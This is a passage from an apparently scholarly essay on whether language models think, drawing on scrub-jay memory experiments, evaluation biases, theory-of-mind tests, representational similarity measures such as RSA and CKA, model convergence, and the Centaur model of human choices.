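The three terms stand for the features a and b share, those only a has and those only b has. The function f weights the features by importance, and θ, α and β set how much each group counts. Suppose we compare a person with a model and with a crow on four features: using language, doing algebra, eating and sleeping. The person has all four, the model has the first two and the crow has the last two. If all the weights are 1, each comparison scores 2 − 2 − 0 = 0. If language and algebra count double, the model scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the crow 2 − 4 = −2. If eating and sleeping count double instead, the model scores −2 and the crow 2.

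So Goodman's point doesn't make similarity useless, though he sometimes suggested it did. We can calculate similarity precisely once we have chosen and weighted the features, but the calculation doesn't show whether we chose the right ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) made a similar criticism in a discussion of natural kinds, where he wrote of "the dubious scientific standing of a general notion of similarity".

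Biologists ran into both problems in the 1960s and 1970s, when some of them tried to classify organisms without theory, by using a computer to group those with similar measurements. According to *Similarity*, the groups changed with the way the researchers combined the measurements. The researchers also had to choose a threshold. Bacteriologists tended to put organisms in the same group at 70% similarity, while other biologists required 90%, 95% or 99%. The methods remained useful for finding clusters in data, but they didn't show which clusters were species.

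A defender of premise 1 therefore has to say in which respect a thinker must be like us. If she says that it must use information flexibly, as we do, we can test a model for flexibility without comparing it to humans. If she says that it must go through the same steps as we do, she has to explain why those steps are necessary for thinking, and answering that humans use them only repeats the premise.

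### How researchers tested a bird's memory

Researchers ascribe capacities to animals without scoring how similar the animals are to humans overall. One of the best-known examples is the research on memory in California scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later.

The capacity in question was episodic memory, or memory for particular events, such as what one ate at last year's birthday party. An animal can know what is where without episodic memory. *Episodic memory in animals?* gives the example of a rat that has learned to press the left lever for water and the right lever for food. The rat can learn this from repeated rewards without remembering any particular occasion. Researchers therefore looked for animals that also remembered when something had happened.

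*Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the sense of time, describes an experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson in which jays hid peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms, but worms rot and peanuts don't. The researchers had raised the birds by hand, so they controlled what the birds knew about worms. One group had learned that worms go bad. When these jays were allowed to search after 4 hours, they went for the worms first, but after 124 hours they avoided the places where they had hidden worms and looked for peanuts.

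This could be because they remembered what they had hidden, where and when, but several simpler hypotheses would also explain it. The researchers designed their experiments to rule out those simpler hypotheses.

| Rival explanation | What the researchers did | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The jays smell the food or notice disturbed sand | They removed all the food before the search | The jays had no such cues but still chose according to the delay |
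| Appetite changes with the time of day | They made the long delay exactly five days longer than the short one | Both searches came at the same time of day |
| Jays forget worms or lose interest in them after a few days | They raised another group that only ever found fresh worms | These jays still searched for worms after 124 hours |
| Jays go by how familiar a tray looks | In later tests, jays hid the two foods on different sides of a tray, 120 hours apart | The jays didn't rely on the tray's familiarity |

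A fixed habit is also unlikely to explain the jays' behavior. According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays that find some food rotting at an unexpected rate change their expectations about other food of that kind. They can learn to look for worms after a long delay but not a short one. They also remember which other birds were watching when they hid the food.

The same kind of test can also count against an animal. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees didn't combine the three kinds of information and instead found rewards by associating them with locations. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than jays are, so a general score for likeness to humans would surely have ranked them higher.

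Researchers call the jays' ability "episodic-like" because many psychologists take episodic memory in people to include consciously reliving the event, which nobody could test in a jay. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) write in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* that after a century of research, it is widely accepted that some birds may have abilities once considered uniquely human.

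Jays and people are both animals with brains, and birds' memory for hidden food depends on the hippocampus, a brain area that human episodic memory also needs. This shared biology makes the ascription more plausible from the start, as it does with other people. But it is a likeness in one specific respect, and researchers still needed controls to find out whether the birds were using smell. With a language model, the alternative explanation is often a memorised answer, which researchers have to rule out in the same way.

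### Two ways to be unfair to a model

The jay experiments would have been a poor test if the birds hadn't been hungry. A similar mistake can distort tests of language models. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call it auxiliary oversight, which is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. Their warning is less sweeping than Cappelen and Dever's because it concerns only this assumption. By competence they mean the computational capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions, as distinct from performance, which is how well the system actually does.

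Their examples include a comparison of how people and models handle nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man beside the doors holds are old". The reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the other nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on difficult sentences like this. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had been given only the test. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

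A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before answering. Its task was to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes it favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Someone who had tested it with only a few passes would have underestimated it.

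People may use such explanations to excuse any failure unless they also predict what will happen when the obstacle is gone. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, in which ABC becomes ABE and the task is to say what MNO becomes (MNQ). Models did well on these, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program that counts. If so, models should recover when they have the tool. If they still fail, counting doesn't explain the failure, and it is evidence that they can't reason by analogy in general.

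Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake mechanistic chauvinism. People make it when they conclude that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from ours, even though they accept that it performs as well as humans or better. Their example is addition. Suppose a person works out 47 + 38 by carrying, while a model adds 50 and 40 and then subtracts 5. If the model's method works for any pair of numbers, the model can add. A model that looked up stored answers could not, because it would fail on any pair missing from its table. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that competence depends on whether the method is general and robust, and that its likeness to ours is irrelevant.

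They consider the objection that human cognition is the only suitable standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of cognition based on language and models learned from human text. They agree that research has to start by looking for capacities like ours. But, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat the human version of a capacity as a guide to where to search, not as a list of necessary conditions. They also leave what a system is made of out of the definitions, since otherwise models would lack every human capacity by definition. Researchers may later have to revise the categories or add new ones that fit models better.

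This seems right for addition, which we can define without mentioning people. It is harder to apply to "understanding", because people disagree about what a general method of understanding would have to achieve. *Six misconceptions about large language models* deals with this by distinguishing functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. Premise 1 is plausible for embodied and experiential understanding but false for functional understanding.

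### Thinking by association

If cognition needn't be like ours, a model might think in a way that we would find strange or limited. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if models think at all, they think only by association. In association, one thought merely triggers another, as "Paris" may bring "France" to mind, whereas in inference a person moves from one belief to another that it supports, for example from "it rained last night" to "the ground is wet". Gottlieb and colleagues count both as thinking, since people naturally say that one thing "made me think of" another.

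They propose to tell the two apart by finding out what can change the transition. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick whenever she smells it. If she learns that she vomited because somebody had poisoned the dish, the smell will probably still make her feel sick. The association can weaken through extinction, when she smells the dish many times without becoming ill, or through counterconditioning, when the smell is repeatedly paired with something pleasant. A transition is probably associative if only these two processes, and not reasons, can directly change it.

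Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to the main ways of changing what a model does:

- **Further pre-training** works like extinction. A model that has only ever seen "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After enough text in which other words follow "sleep", it stops.
- **Training on human ratings** works like counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it.
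- **Changing the temperature** alters the output without targeting any particular transition, so they compare it to stimulating a brain with electrodes.

Conversation is the difficult case. If someone tells a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, it may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, which looks like a response to a reason. Models can also pick up a new rule from a prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that a thinker can respond to a reason only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, and that its weights don't change during a conversation.

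The argument's weak point is its assumption about where beliefs have to be. Some people with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their minds in response to reasons, even though they can't form lasting memories of what anyone tells them. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs, so they would need to explain why a model's activations couldn't contain a passing judgement that Baltimore isn't in Texas.

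This assumption also makes their claim hard to refute. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so by their standard no response to an argument, however sensible, would show that the model can infer. A model whose weights changed in the right way after it read a single good argument might count against them. Evidence from inside a model might too. They discuss one theory on which a transition between thoughts is an inference if a built-in rule produces it because of the thoughts' structure, whatever the thoughts are about. They cite evidence that networks of this type don't handle variables as such rules require.

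To look for such a rule, researchers could tell a model that all wugs are daxes and that a certain stone is a wug, then repeat the test with cities and numbers. The words are invented, so the model can't have learned an association between them in training. If the same internal step produced the right conclusion each time and responded only to the form of the sentences, that would be strong evidence against the claim that models think only by association. A correct answer alone would not be enough, because a model might repeat the most recent new word.

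Keller and Eisenmann think there is already evidence of reasoning inside models. They cite research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers traced the model's activations and found that it first arrived at Texas and then at Austin, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as two-step symbolic reasoning. But someone thinking of Dallas might also get to Texas by association, and from there to Austin. The intermediate step is good evidence that the model didn't just recall the answer to the whole question, but it doesn't show which kind of thinking produced that step.

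### Capacities that come in degrees

Keller and Eisenmann's main example of a capacity that lies on a continuum is theory of mind. They focus on a test that the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed slightly. In the original, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original but still answered "chocolate" in Ullman's version. Ullman concluded that whatever is inside such models is "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

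Keller and Eisenmann think this conclusion follows only if theory of mind is all or nothing. They report that other researchers traced many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. A model that has learned only from text has never looked through a transparent bag, and may not realise that a person standing in front of one can see what is inside. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. So the models may have been able to represent what someone believes but have failed to work out what she could see.

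Other results they cite also fall between complete success and complete failure. On a set of newly written tasks, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. On 40 new false-belief stories, it did about as well as six-year-old children. GPT-4 is now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but they are consistent with the idea that a system can have part of a capacity.

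A middling score can come from a modest ability to keep track of beliefs, or from memory of similar stories. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 stories right. If it has a modest ability, it should do worse as the stories get more complicated, whether or not they are familiar. But it may instead get all 60 stories that resemble its training text right and all 40 unfamiliar ones wrong. That pattern would count against a partial capacity, because memory would explain every result. Without checking which kinds of stories the model gets wrong, someone who treats capacities as graded could describe any score above zero as a little theory of mind, even though guessing would get about half the answers right if each question had only two options.

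The finding about the transparent bag needs a further check for a similar reason. If the prompt includes the hint that anyone who looks at the bag will see popcorn, a model could answer "popcorn" just because the word is there. Researchers could keep the hint but change the story so that the woman never looks at the bag and a trusted friend tells her it contains chocolate. A model that keeps track of her beliefs should answer "chocolate". If it still answers "popcorn", it probably took the answer from the hint.

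## What existing measures of internal similarity compute

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of measures for comparing internal representations at over 100.

### Comparing a brain with a network

To compare a brain with a language model, researchers give both the same stimuli, such as a list of sentences, and compare the responses over the whole list. They can't compare the two part by part, because a brain scan measures activity in thousands of voxels (small blocks of tissue), and no voxel has a counterpart among the thousands of activations in a layer of the model. Let X be a table of the model's activations with one row per stimulus, and Y the corresponding table for the brain. The two tables have the same number of rows but usually different numbers of columns.

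Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between stimuli. A researcher calculates how far apart each pair of rows is in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(distances in X, distances in Y)

With 100 sentences, each list contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 distances. The correlation ρ is typically Spearman's, which depends only on the ranking of the distances. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that RSA lets researchers choose both the kind of distance and the kind of correlation.

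Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes both choices for them. The researcher first subtracts from every column its own average, which gives the centred tables X꜀ and Y꜀, and then calculates

CKA(X, Y) = ‖X꜀ᵀY꜀‖² / (‖X꜀ᵀX꜀‖ · ‖Y꜀ᵀY꜀‖)

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Lecture slides from Stanford give an equivalent, more intuitive description. For each system, one makes a table of how similar every pair of stimuli is. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables and runs from 0 to 1.

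The third measure, linear predictivity, involves fitting. The researcher divides the stimuli into a training set and a test set, and uses the training set to find the weights B that best turn activations into brain data:

choose B to minimise ‖Y_train − X_train B‖²

The score is the correlation between the predictions X_test B and the actual brain data for the test stimuli, which were not used in fitting. Many researchers also penalize large weights, a method called ridge regression.

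The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against confusing predictivity with similarity, because predictivity depends on which system is used to predict the other. A network's activations may predict brain data well while the brain data predict the activations badly. This would happen if the network encoded everything the brain encodes and much more.

Each measure ignores certain differences by design:

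| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranked distances | The order of the distances between stimuli | Shifting, rotating or enlarging the whole arrangement, and any distortion that leaves the distances in the same order |
| Linear CKA | The similarities between stimuli after centring | Shifting, rotating or enlarging the whole arrangement |
| Linear predictivity | How well weighted sums of activations reproduce the brain data | Any reversible linear change to the activations, and anything in the model that the brain data lack |

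Suppose one column of a model's activations represents the size of an object and another its colour. If we multiply the colour column by 100, the activations still contain the same information, and a regression can undo the change by making one weight 100 times smaller. Linear predictivity therefore stays the same if there is no penalty on the weights. But CKA can change a lot, because objects that differ in colour are now much further apart than objects that differ only in size.

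### Two models in opposite order

A small example shows how two of these measures can disagree about which model is more like us. Suppose that a human and two models, M and N, each represent the words "robin", "sparrow" and "trout" by a single number. The human's numbers are 0, 1 and 3, M's are 0, 1 and 100, and N's are 0, 1.6 and 3. This gives the following distances:

| | Robin to sparrow | Sparrow to trout | Robin to trout |
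|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| N | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3 |

M's distances are in the same order as the human's, so its rank correlation is 1.0. In N the two shorter distances have changed places. Two ranks are each off by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2, and Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5

For CKA we first centre the numbers. The human's become −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, M's become −33.7, −32.7 and 66.3, and N's become −1.53, 0.07 and 1.47. We then multiply the human's numbers by the model's, add up the products, and divide the square of that sum by the two sums of squares:

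CKA(human, M) = 166.3² / (4.67 × 6,601) ≈ 0.90

CKA(human, N) = 4.47² / (4.67 × 4.51) ≈ 0.95

So M is more like the human by RSA, and N is more like the human by CKA. Both calculations are correct. M greatly exaggerates how different a trout is from a bird, which a rank correlation ignores. N slightly misplaces the sparrow, which hardly affects CKA but puts the sparrow nearer to the trout than to the robin. M therefore matches the human on which word is most similar to "sparrow" and N doesn't, though N is better if we care about roughly how large the differences are. As Goodman argued, we have to choose the respect of comparison before a similarity score means anything.

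Linear predictivity doesn't break the tie between M and N, because which one comes closer to the human depends on the word we hold out. If we fit a line to the two birds and predict the human's number for "trout", which is 3, M gives 100 and N gives about 1.9, so N comes closer. If we hold out "robin" instead, where the human's number is 0, M gives about 1.0 and N about −1.3, so M comes closer.

Three words are too few for a real study. They give three distances, so a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two ranks changes it a lot. A single swap would hardly change it if there were thousands of distances, and the measures might then agree much better.

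### How much the measures disagree in practice

Measures of internal similarity agree only moderately when researchers use them to compare networks with brains. In a 2024 study, revised in July 2026, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues scored a collection of models with ridge regression, RSA and CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reports that the scores correlate at 0.73 for ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 for ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. At 0.64, one score accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other, so the most brain-like model by RSA may well not be the most brain-like by CKA.

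The lowest correlation is between RSA and CKA, the two measures that are mathematically closest. The Transmitter explains that they become formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Seemingly minor decisions about how to calculate a score can therefore matter as much as the choice of measure.

We can also test the measures themselves. Wu and colleagues took 35 networks that recognise images and sorted them into six families by architecture and by whether engineers had trained them with labelled pictures. They reasoned that a good measure should find two networks from the same family more alike than two from different families. To score each measure they used d′, which is the difference between the average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread:

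d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between))

If pairs from the same family average 0.8, pairs from different families average 0.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 2, which researchers conventionally regard as strong separation. RSA separated the families best, with a d′ of 3.95, and linear predictivity did worst, with 2.02. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, scored 3.59, and Procrustes alignment, which rotates one arrangement onto the other, scored 3.03. Methods separated the families less well when they had more freedom to transform one network's activations into another's.

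The same group (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more measures and with brain data in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. They found that CKA separated the networks almost as well as RSA did (3.91). They then used scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, and checked whether the same visual region in two people was more alike, by each measure, than two different regions. The measures that allow little transformation again did better.

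Whether this is a reason to prefer RSA or CKA depends on what we want to find. In the earlier study, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test rests on the intuition that families should differ, although networks from different families may in fact be alike. Someone who wants to know only what information a system makes available could reasonably prefer linear predictivity because it ignores the family traits.

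Wu and colleagues also combined the measures. Their method keeps similarities that appear in several measures and weakens those that appear in only one, and it raised d′ for the networks to 12.42. But the score it gives a pair of systems depends partly on how similar they are to the other systems in the set. Adding or removing a few models could therefore change a pair's score even if the pair itself hasn't changed, which makes it hard to set a fixed threshold for "enough like a human".

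Measures can also be judged by how well they agree with behaviour. Bo, Soni and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024). They found that CKA and Procrustes alignment matched behavioural measures best, while linear predictivity matched them only moderately. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many networks in that study performed badly or had random weights, and they predict the opposite result for networks that have mastered a hard task. Nobody has tested this yet.

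In simulations, researchers know the right answer in advance because one network stands in for the brain. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes simulations by Han and colleagues in which CKA ranked the true network highest whenever it was among the candidates. Linear regression identified most but not all of the networks. When the true network wasn't available, CKA could not reliably identify even its family. The true network is never available in comparisons with the human brain, because no existing model is an exact copy of it. Brain recordings are also much noisier than the simulated data.

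The disagreement affects the question of whether systems become more like us as they improve, which matters for language models too. Among networks that classify images, the answer has varied across studies. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, scores on Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, rose with accuracy and then levelled off. One study that used RSA found that larger models were no closer to people's judgements of similarity, and another found that more complex models were less like the human brain. These studies used different human data as well as different measures, so the measures may not fully explain the conflict.

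### What to compare

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have spent a decade on the wrong choice, since every measure starts from a set of stimuli that someone has already selected and grouped. To test how much this selection affects the result, they used vowels, whose correct arrangement is known independently of any model. A vowel's sound depends largely on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can measure from a recording. These two values give each vowel a position on a map, and RSA can then measure how closely a network's arrangement of the vowels matches it.

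They compared 27 representations in 15 languages. Networks trained on speech and other audio had a median score of 0.90, only slightly higher than the 0.85 for simple acoustic features, which involve no learning. Networks with random weights scored 0.50, and a network trained only on pictures scored 0.33. Without these reference points, a reader might take a score of 0.50 to mean a moderate understanding of speech.

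They then drew random sets of five from the 28 English vowel categories and calculated the trained networks' lead over the simple features for each set. The lead they were trying to measure was about 0.05, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two random sets. The number of vowels made no measurable difference on average, so the lead depended on which vowels they used. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarser categories made weak models look better than they were.

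The title of their paper slightly overstates the case. On sets of ordinary size, the choice of vowels changed the size of the lead more than the choice of measure did, but it changed the ranking of the models less. Rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.93, which fell to 0.54 for sets of five. The detailed results on selection also come only from English.

Still, the problem is probably worse when we compare a person with a language model. Someone has to choose the sentences, and a list of simple statements about animals might make the two look much more alike than a list of jokes would. We have no independent map of thoughts like the one for vowels, so we couldn't tell which list led to the right answer.

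### Whether capable models are becoming alike

The choice of measure would matter less if all capable systems were converging on the same representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, they approach a shared representation of the world, even if one has learned from text and another from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Both kinds of data come from the same world, in which robins have more in common with sparrows than with trout. If the hypothesis is right and extends to people, we would expect models to become more like us as they improve.

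One of the measures behind the hypothesis is mutual nearest neighbours. For each stimulus i, the researcher finds the k closest other stimuli in each system and calculates the share that both lists contain:

mutual kNN(X, Y) = average over i of |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k

In the example with three words and k = 1, M has the same nearest neighbour as the human for every word and scores 1. N differs only for "sparrow" and scores 0.67.

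Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher scores by chance. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. Suppose two systems assign d random numbers to each of n stimuli. They have nothing in common, but if the numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution, linear CKA comes out at about

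d / (n + d)

With 1,000 stimuli, that chance level is 0.09 for 100 activations and 0.80 for 4,000. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), however wide the model is. With ten neighbours and 1,001 stimuli, that is 1%.

The other reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so they try every pair and report the best score. A model with 32 layers and one with 48 give 1,536 pairs, and the best of 1,536 scores will tend to be higher by chance than the best of 100.

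Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibration. They shuffle the rows of one table, so that the model's response to "robin" might be matched with the other system's response to "trout", then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows what scores arise when there is no real relationship. If c is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

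(raw score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the raw score is below c

A raw score of 0.85 with c = 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a raw score of 0.50 with c = 0.10 becomes 0.44, so the pair with the lower raw score ends up with the higher score.

After calibration, much of the evidence for convergence disappeared. Measures that depend on the whole arrangement of representations, such as CKA, no longer rose clearly with model size. Mutual nearest neighbours still showed significant agreement between image models and text models, but the distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other.

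*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. For each system, the measure connects all the stimuli by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree. It then calculates the share of links that two systems have in common. In the three-word example, the tree runs from robin to sparrow to trout in all three systems, so both models score 1.

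By this measure too, more capable models were more alike after calibration. When You and colleagues also required the shared links to match in length across the two systems, the similarity weakened and its rise with capability flattened. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and overall, but much less on how far apart the items are.

How strict they were about distances matters here. They gave each shared link a weight of

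w = exp(−|log Dˣ − log Dʸ| / τ)

where Dˣ and Dʸ are its lengths in the two systems after a correction for overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps about 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01, which You and colleagues call the moderate setting. Two people would probably fail such a test as well, so the weak agreement on distances doesn't show that the models are very different.

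*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares 14 models on 75 behaviours, which gives 91 pairs. After calibration, similarity rose with the capability of the pair under RSA (correlation 0.68) and mutual nearest neighbours (0.40), but fell under CKA (−0.38). RSA covers the whole arrangement, so the rise under RSA doesn't fit the view that only local neighbourhoods converge. It fits You and colleagues' account better, because this study's version of RSA uses only the order of the similarities. Even so, someone using only CKA would have found no sign that more capable models were more alike.

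These results all compare networks with other networks, but some evidence connects them to people. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* breaks each network's response to pictures into separate dimensions and finds that those shared by many networks also tend to be more similar to activity in the human visual cortex. This held in every layer, for each person scanned, and when each dimension had to match a single counterpart. It suggests that at least some of what networks converge on is also present in people, though the evidence is about vision, not reasoning or language.

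### Hard tasks and similar solutions

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical reason for optimism by proving versions of the contravariance principle for certain networks. Resnik doubted that the principle holds for language.

Their first theorem is about a common kind of unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of the unit's output against this total has a kink at zero. Suppose a reversible linear transformation turns network A's activations into network B's, both before and after the units set negative totals to zero. The transformation can stretch and mix activations, but it can't create or remove a kink. B's kinks must therefore lie where A's do, so the individual units must match one to one, apart from scale. The loose kind of likeness, which linear predictivity measures, then implies the strict kind.

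This applies only to units that the task really uses. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and m the smallest number that any network of that design needs to use in order to solve the task to a given accuracy. Then

share of units that match ≥ m / d

The theorem guarantees that at least 80% of all the units match if a task needs 800 of 1,000, but only 5% if it needs 50, so the guarantee is weak for easy tasks.

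According to the second theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match up to a linear transformation, their earlier layers must match too, except for vanishingly rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable", and that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot".

Yamins and Nayebi say that the measures don't all become interchangeable. Suppose one network has one unit for size and one for colour, and another has nine copies of the size unit and one colour unit. Linear regression treats the two as equivalent, but RSA and CKA don't, because size dominates the distances in the second network. Yamins and Nayebi show how to remove such duplication before using RSA or CKA. They also find that in transformers, the design behind current language models, individual units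 match in some parts of the model but not in the vectors that carry each token's information from layer to layer. Looking for matching units only in those vectors could therefore miss a likeness that exists elsewhere in the model.

The theorems also have demanding conditions. We don't know whether brains or language models are free of redundant units, or whether training steers networks towards the rare exceptions, and Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions to future work. More seriously for our purposes, the two systems must solve the same task and already agree at the end. People and language models both produce sentences, but language models learn mainly to predict text, while people learn to speak as they also find food and make friends.

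Yamins and Nayebi have a version of the second theorem for networks that agree only approximately, but errors can grow quickly going back through the layers. Each layer has a constant L that limits how much the error can increase, and the guarantee depends on the product of the squares of these constants. If L were 2 in each of five layers, the squared error at the end would be multiplied by 4⁵ = 1,024. They haven't calculated the constants for real networks, so we can't yet say whether the guarantee is useful for comparing a person and a model that give somewhat different answers.

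There is also some evidence against inevitable convergence. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares image classifiers with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, and finds that the networks became less similar to the monkeys as they got better at classifying photographs. A defender of the theory could answer that this task is too narrow to force a network into a monkey's solution. That may be true, but unless we can measure how hard a task is before we see whether the solutions converge, the theory could explain any result.

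### What an agreed measure would leave open

Even if researchers settled on one measure and one list of sentences, they would still need to know what the scores mean. According to the project page for *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, it is unclear "what constitutes a 'good' score". The project adjusts artificial data step by step to maximize its similarity to real recordings, so that researchers can see which features of the data a high score requires.

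Calibration supplies the bottom of the scale, and comparing people with each other can supply the top. For example, if chance gives 0.10, two people typically score 0.55 against each other, and a model scores 0.40 against a person, the model has covered two-thirds of the distance between chance and the human baseline:

(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.55 − 0.10) ≈ 0.67

The baseline can change how we read a result. In the study of monkeys, two networks were about as similar to each other as two monkeys were, but a network and a monkey were consistently less similar. Without the scores between pairs of monkeys, we could have attributed the low scores between networks and monkeys to noisy recordings.

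In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose making this baseline the standard. A model passes if its behaviour and internal representations differ from an individual's no more than individuals' differ from one another's.

The baseline can also help to choose the measure. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, look for the strictest kind of transformation that still accurately turns one animal's responses into another's, and then use the same kind to compare models with brains. A method is too strict for comparing a person with a model if it makes two healthy people come out as unlike, but it may hide real differences if it is looser than it needs to be for people. This is a principled way to narrow the choice, much as Regnault chose between types of thermometer by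 checking whether those of the same type agreed.

None of this sets the threshold for saying that a model thinks. Passing Feather and colleagues' test would strongly support the claim that a model represents things as humans do. But a model that fails it could still think in its own way, unless premise 1 is true.

Similar representations can also come from different processes. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports simulations in which two systems got high RSA scores although they classified objects in qualitatively different ways. This can happen when two features vary together in the pictures. If every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, one system can go by shape and the other by background, and both will represent a horse as more like a cow than a bus. The two systems would differ on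 a picture of a horse on a road. Sentence length or word frequency could cause the same problem in comparisons that use text.

A high score for a network's final output can hide differences in its earlier stages. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined a leading network that predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex from the video the mouse is watching. They recorded how each of the network's units responded to moving patterns, as a physiologist would with neurons. A middle stage behaved much like the mouse's cortex. But an early stage contained a group of units that stayed strongly active whatever the pattern, which nothing in the mouse's retina does. The last stage made its accurate predictions by combining many specialised features, which Bertram and colleagues consider biologically implausible. We can call this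 network similar or dissimilar to a mouse only if we say which stage we mean.

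## What predicting human choices and brain activity shows

Researchers can train a model to predict what people do and ask what its success implies, instead of comparing its inner states with a person's. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in Nature in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They say that Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and that its training brought its internal representations closer to human brain activity. If such predictions required a human-like process, Centaur would be good evidence that a language model can think much as we do.

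### How Centaur learned to predict people

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of data. The data came from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then every choice and its result. They trained Centaur to predict only the words that recorded a choice. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a set of added weights equal to 0.15% of the original number.

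They scored its predictions by negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.693. Calculating e^(−NLL) turns a score back into a typical probability.

The researchers kept 10% of the participants out of the training data. Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to what these people did (a score of 0.44, where lower is better), compared with 56% for Llama without fine-tuning (0.58) and 57% for a collection of specialised psychological models (0.56). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

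Centaur also did better than its rivals on experiments that were missing from its training data:

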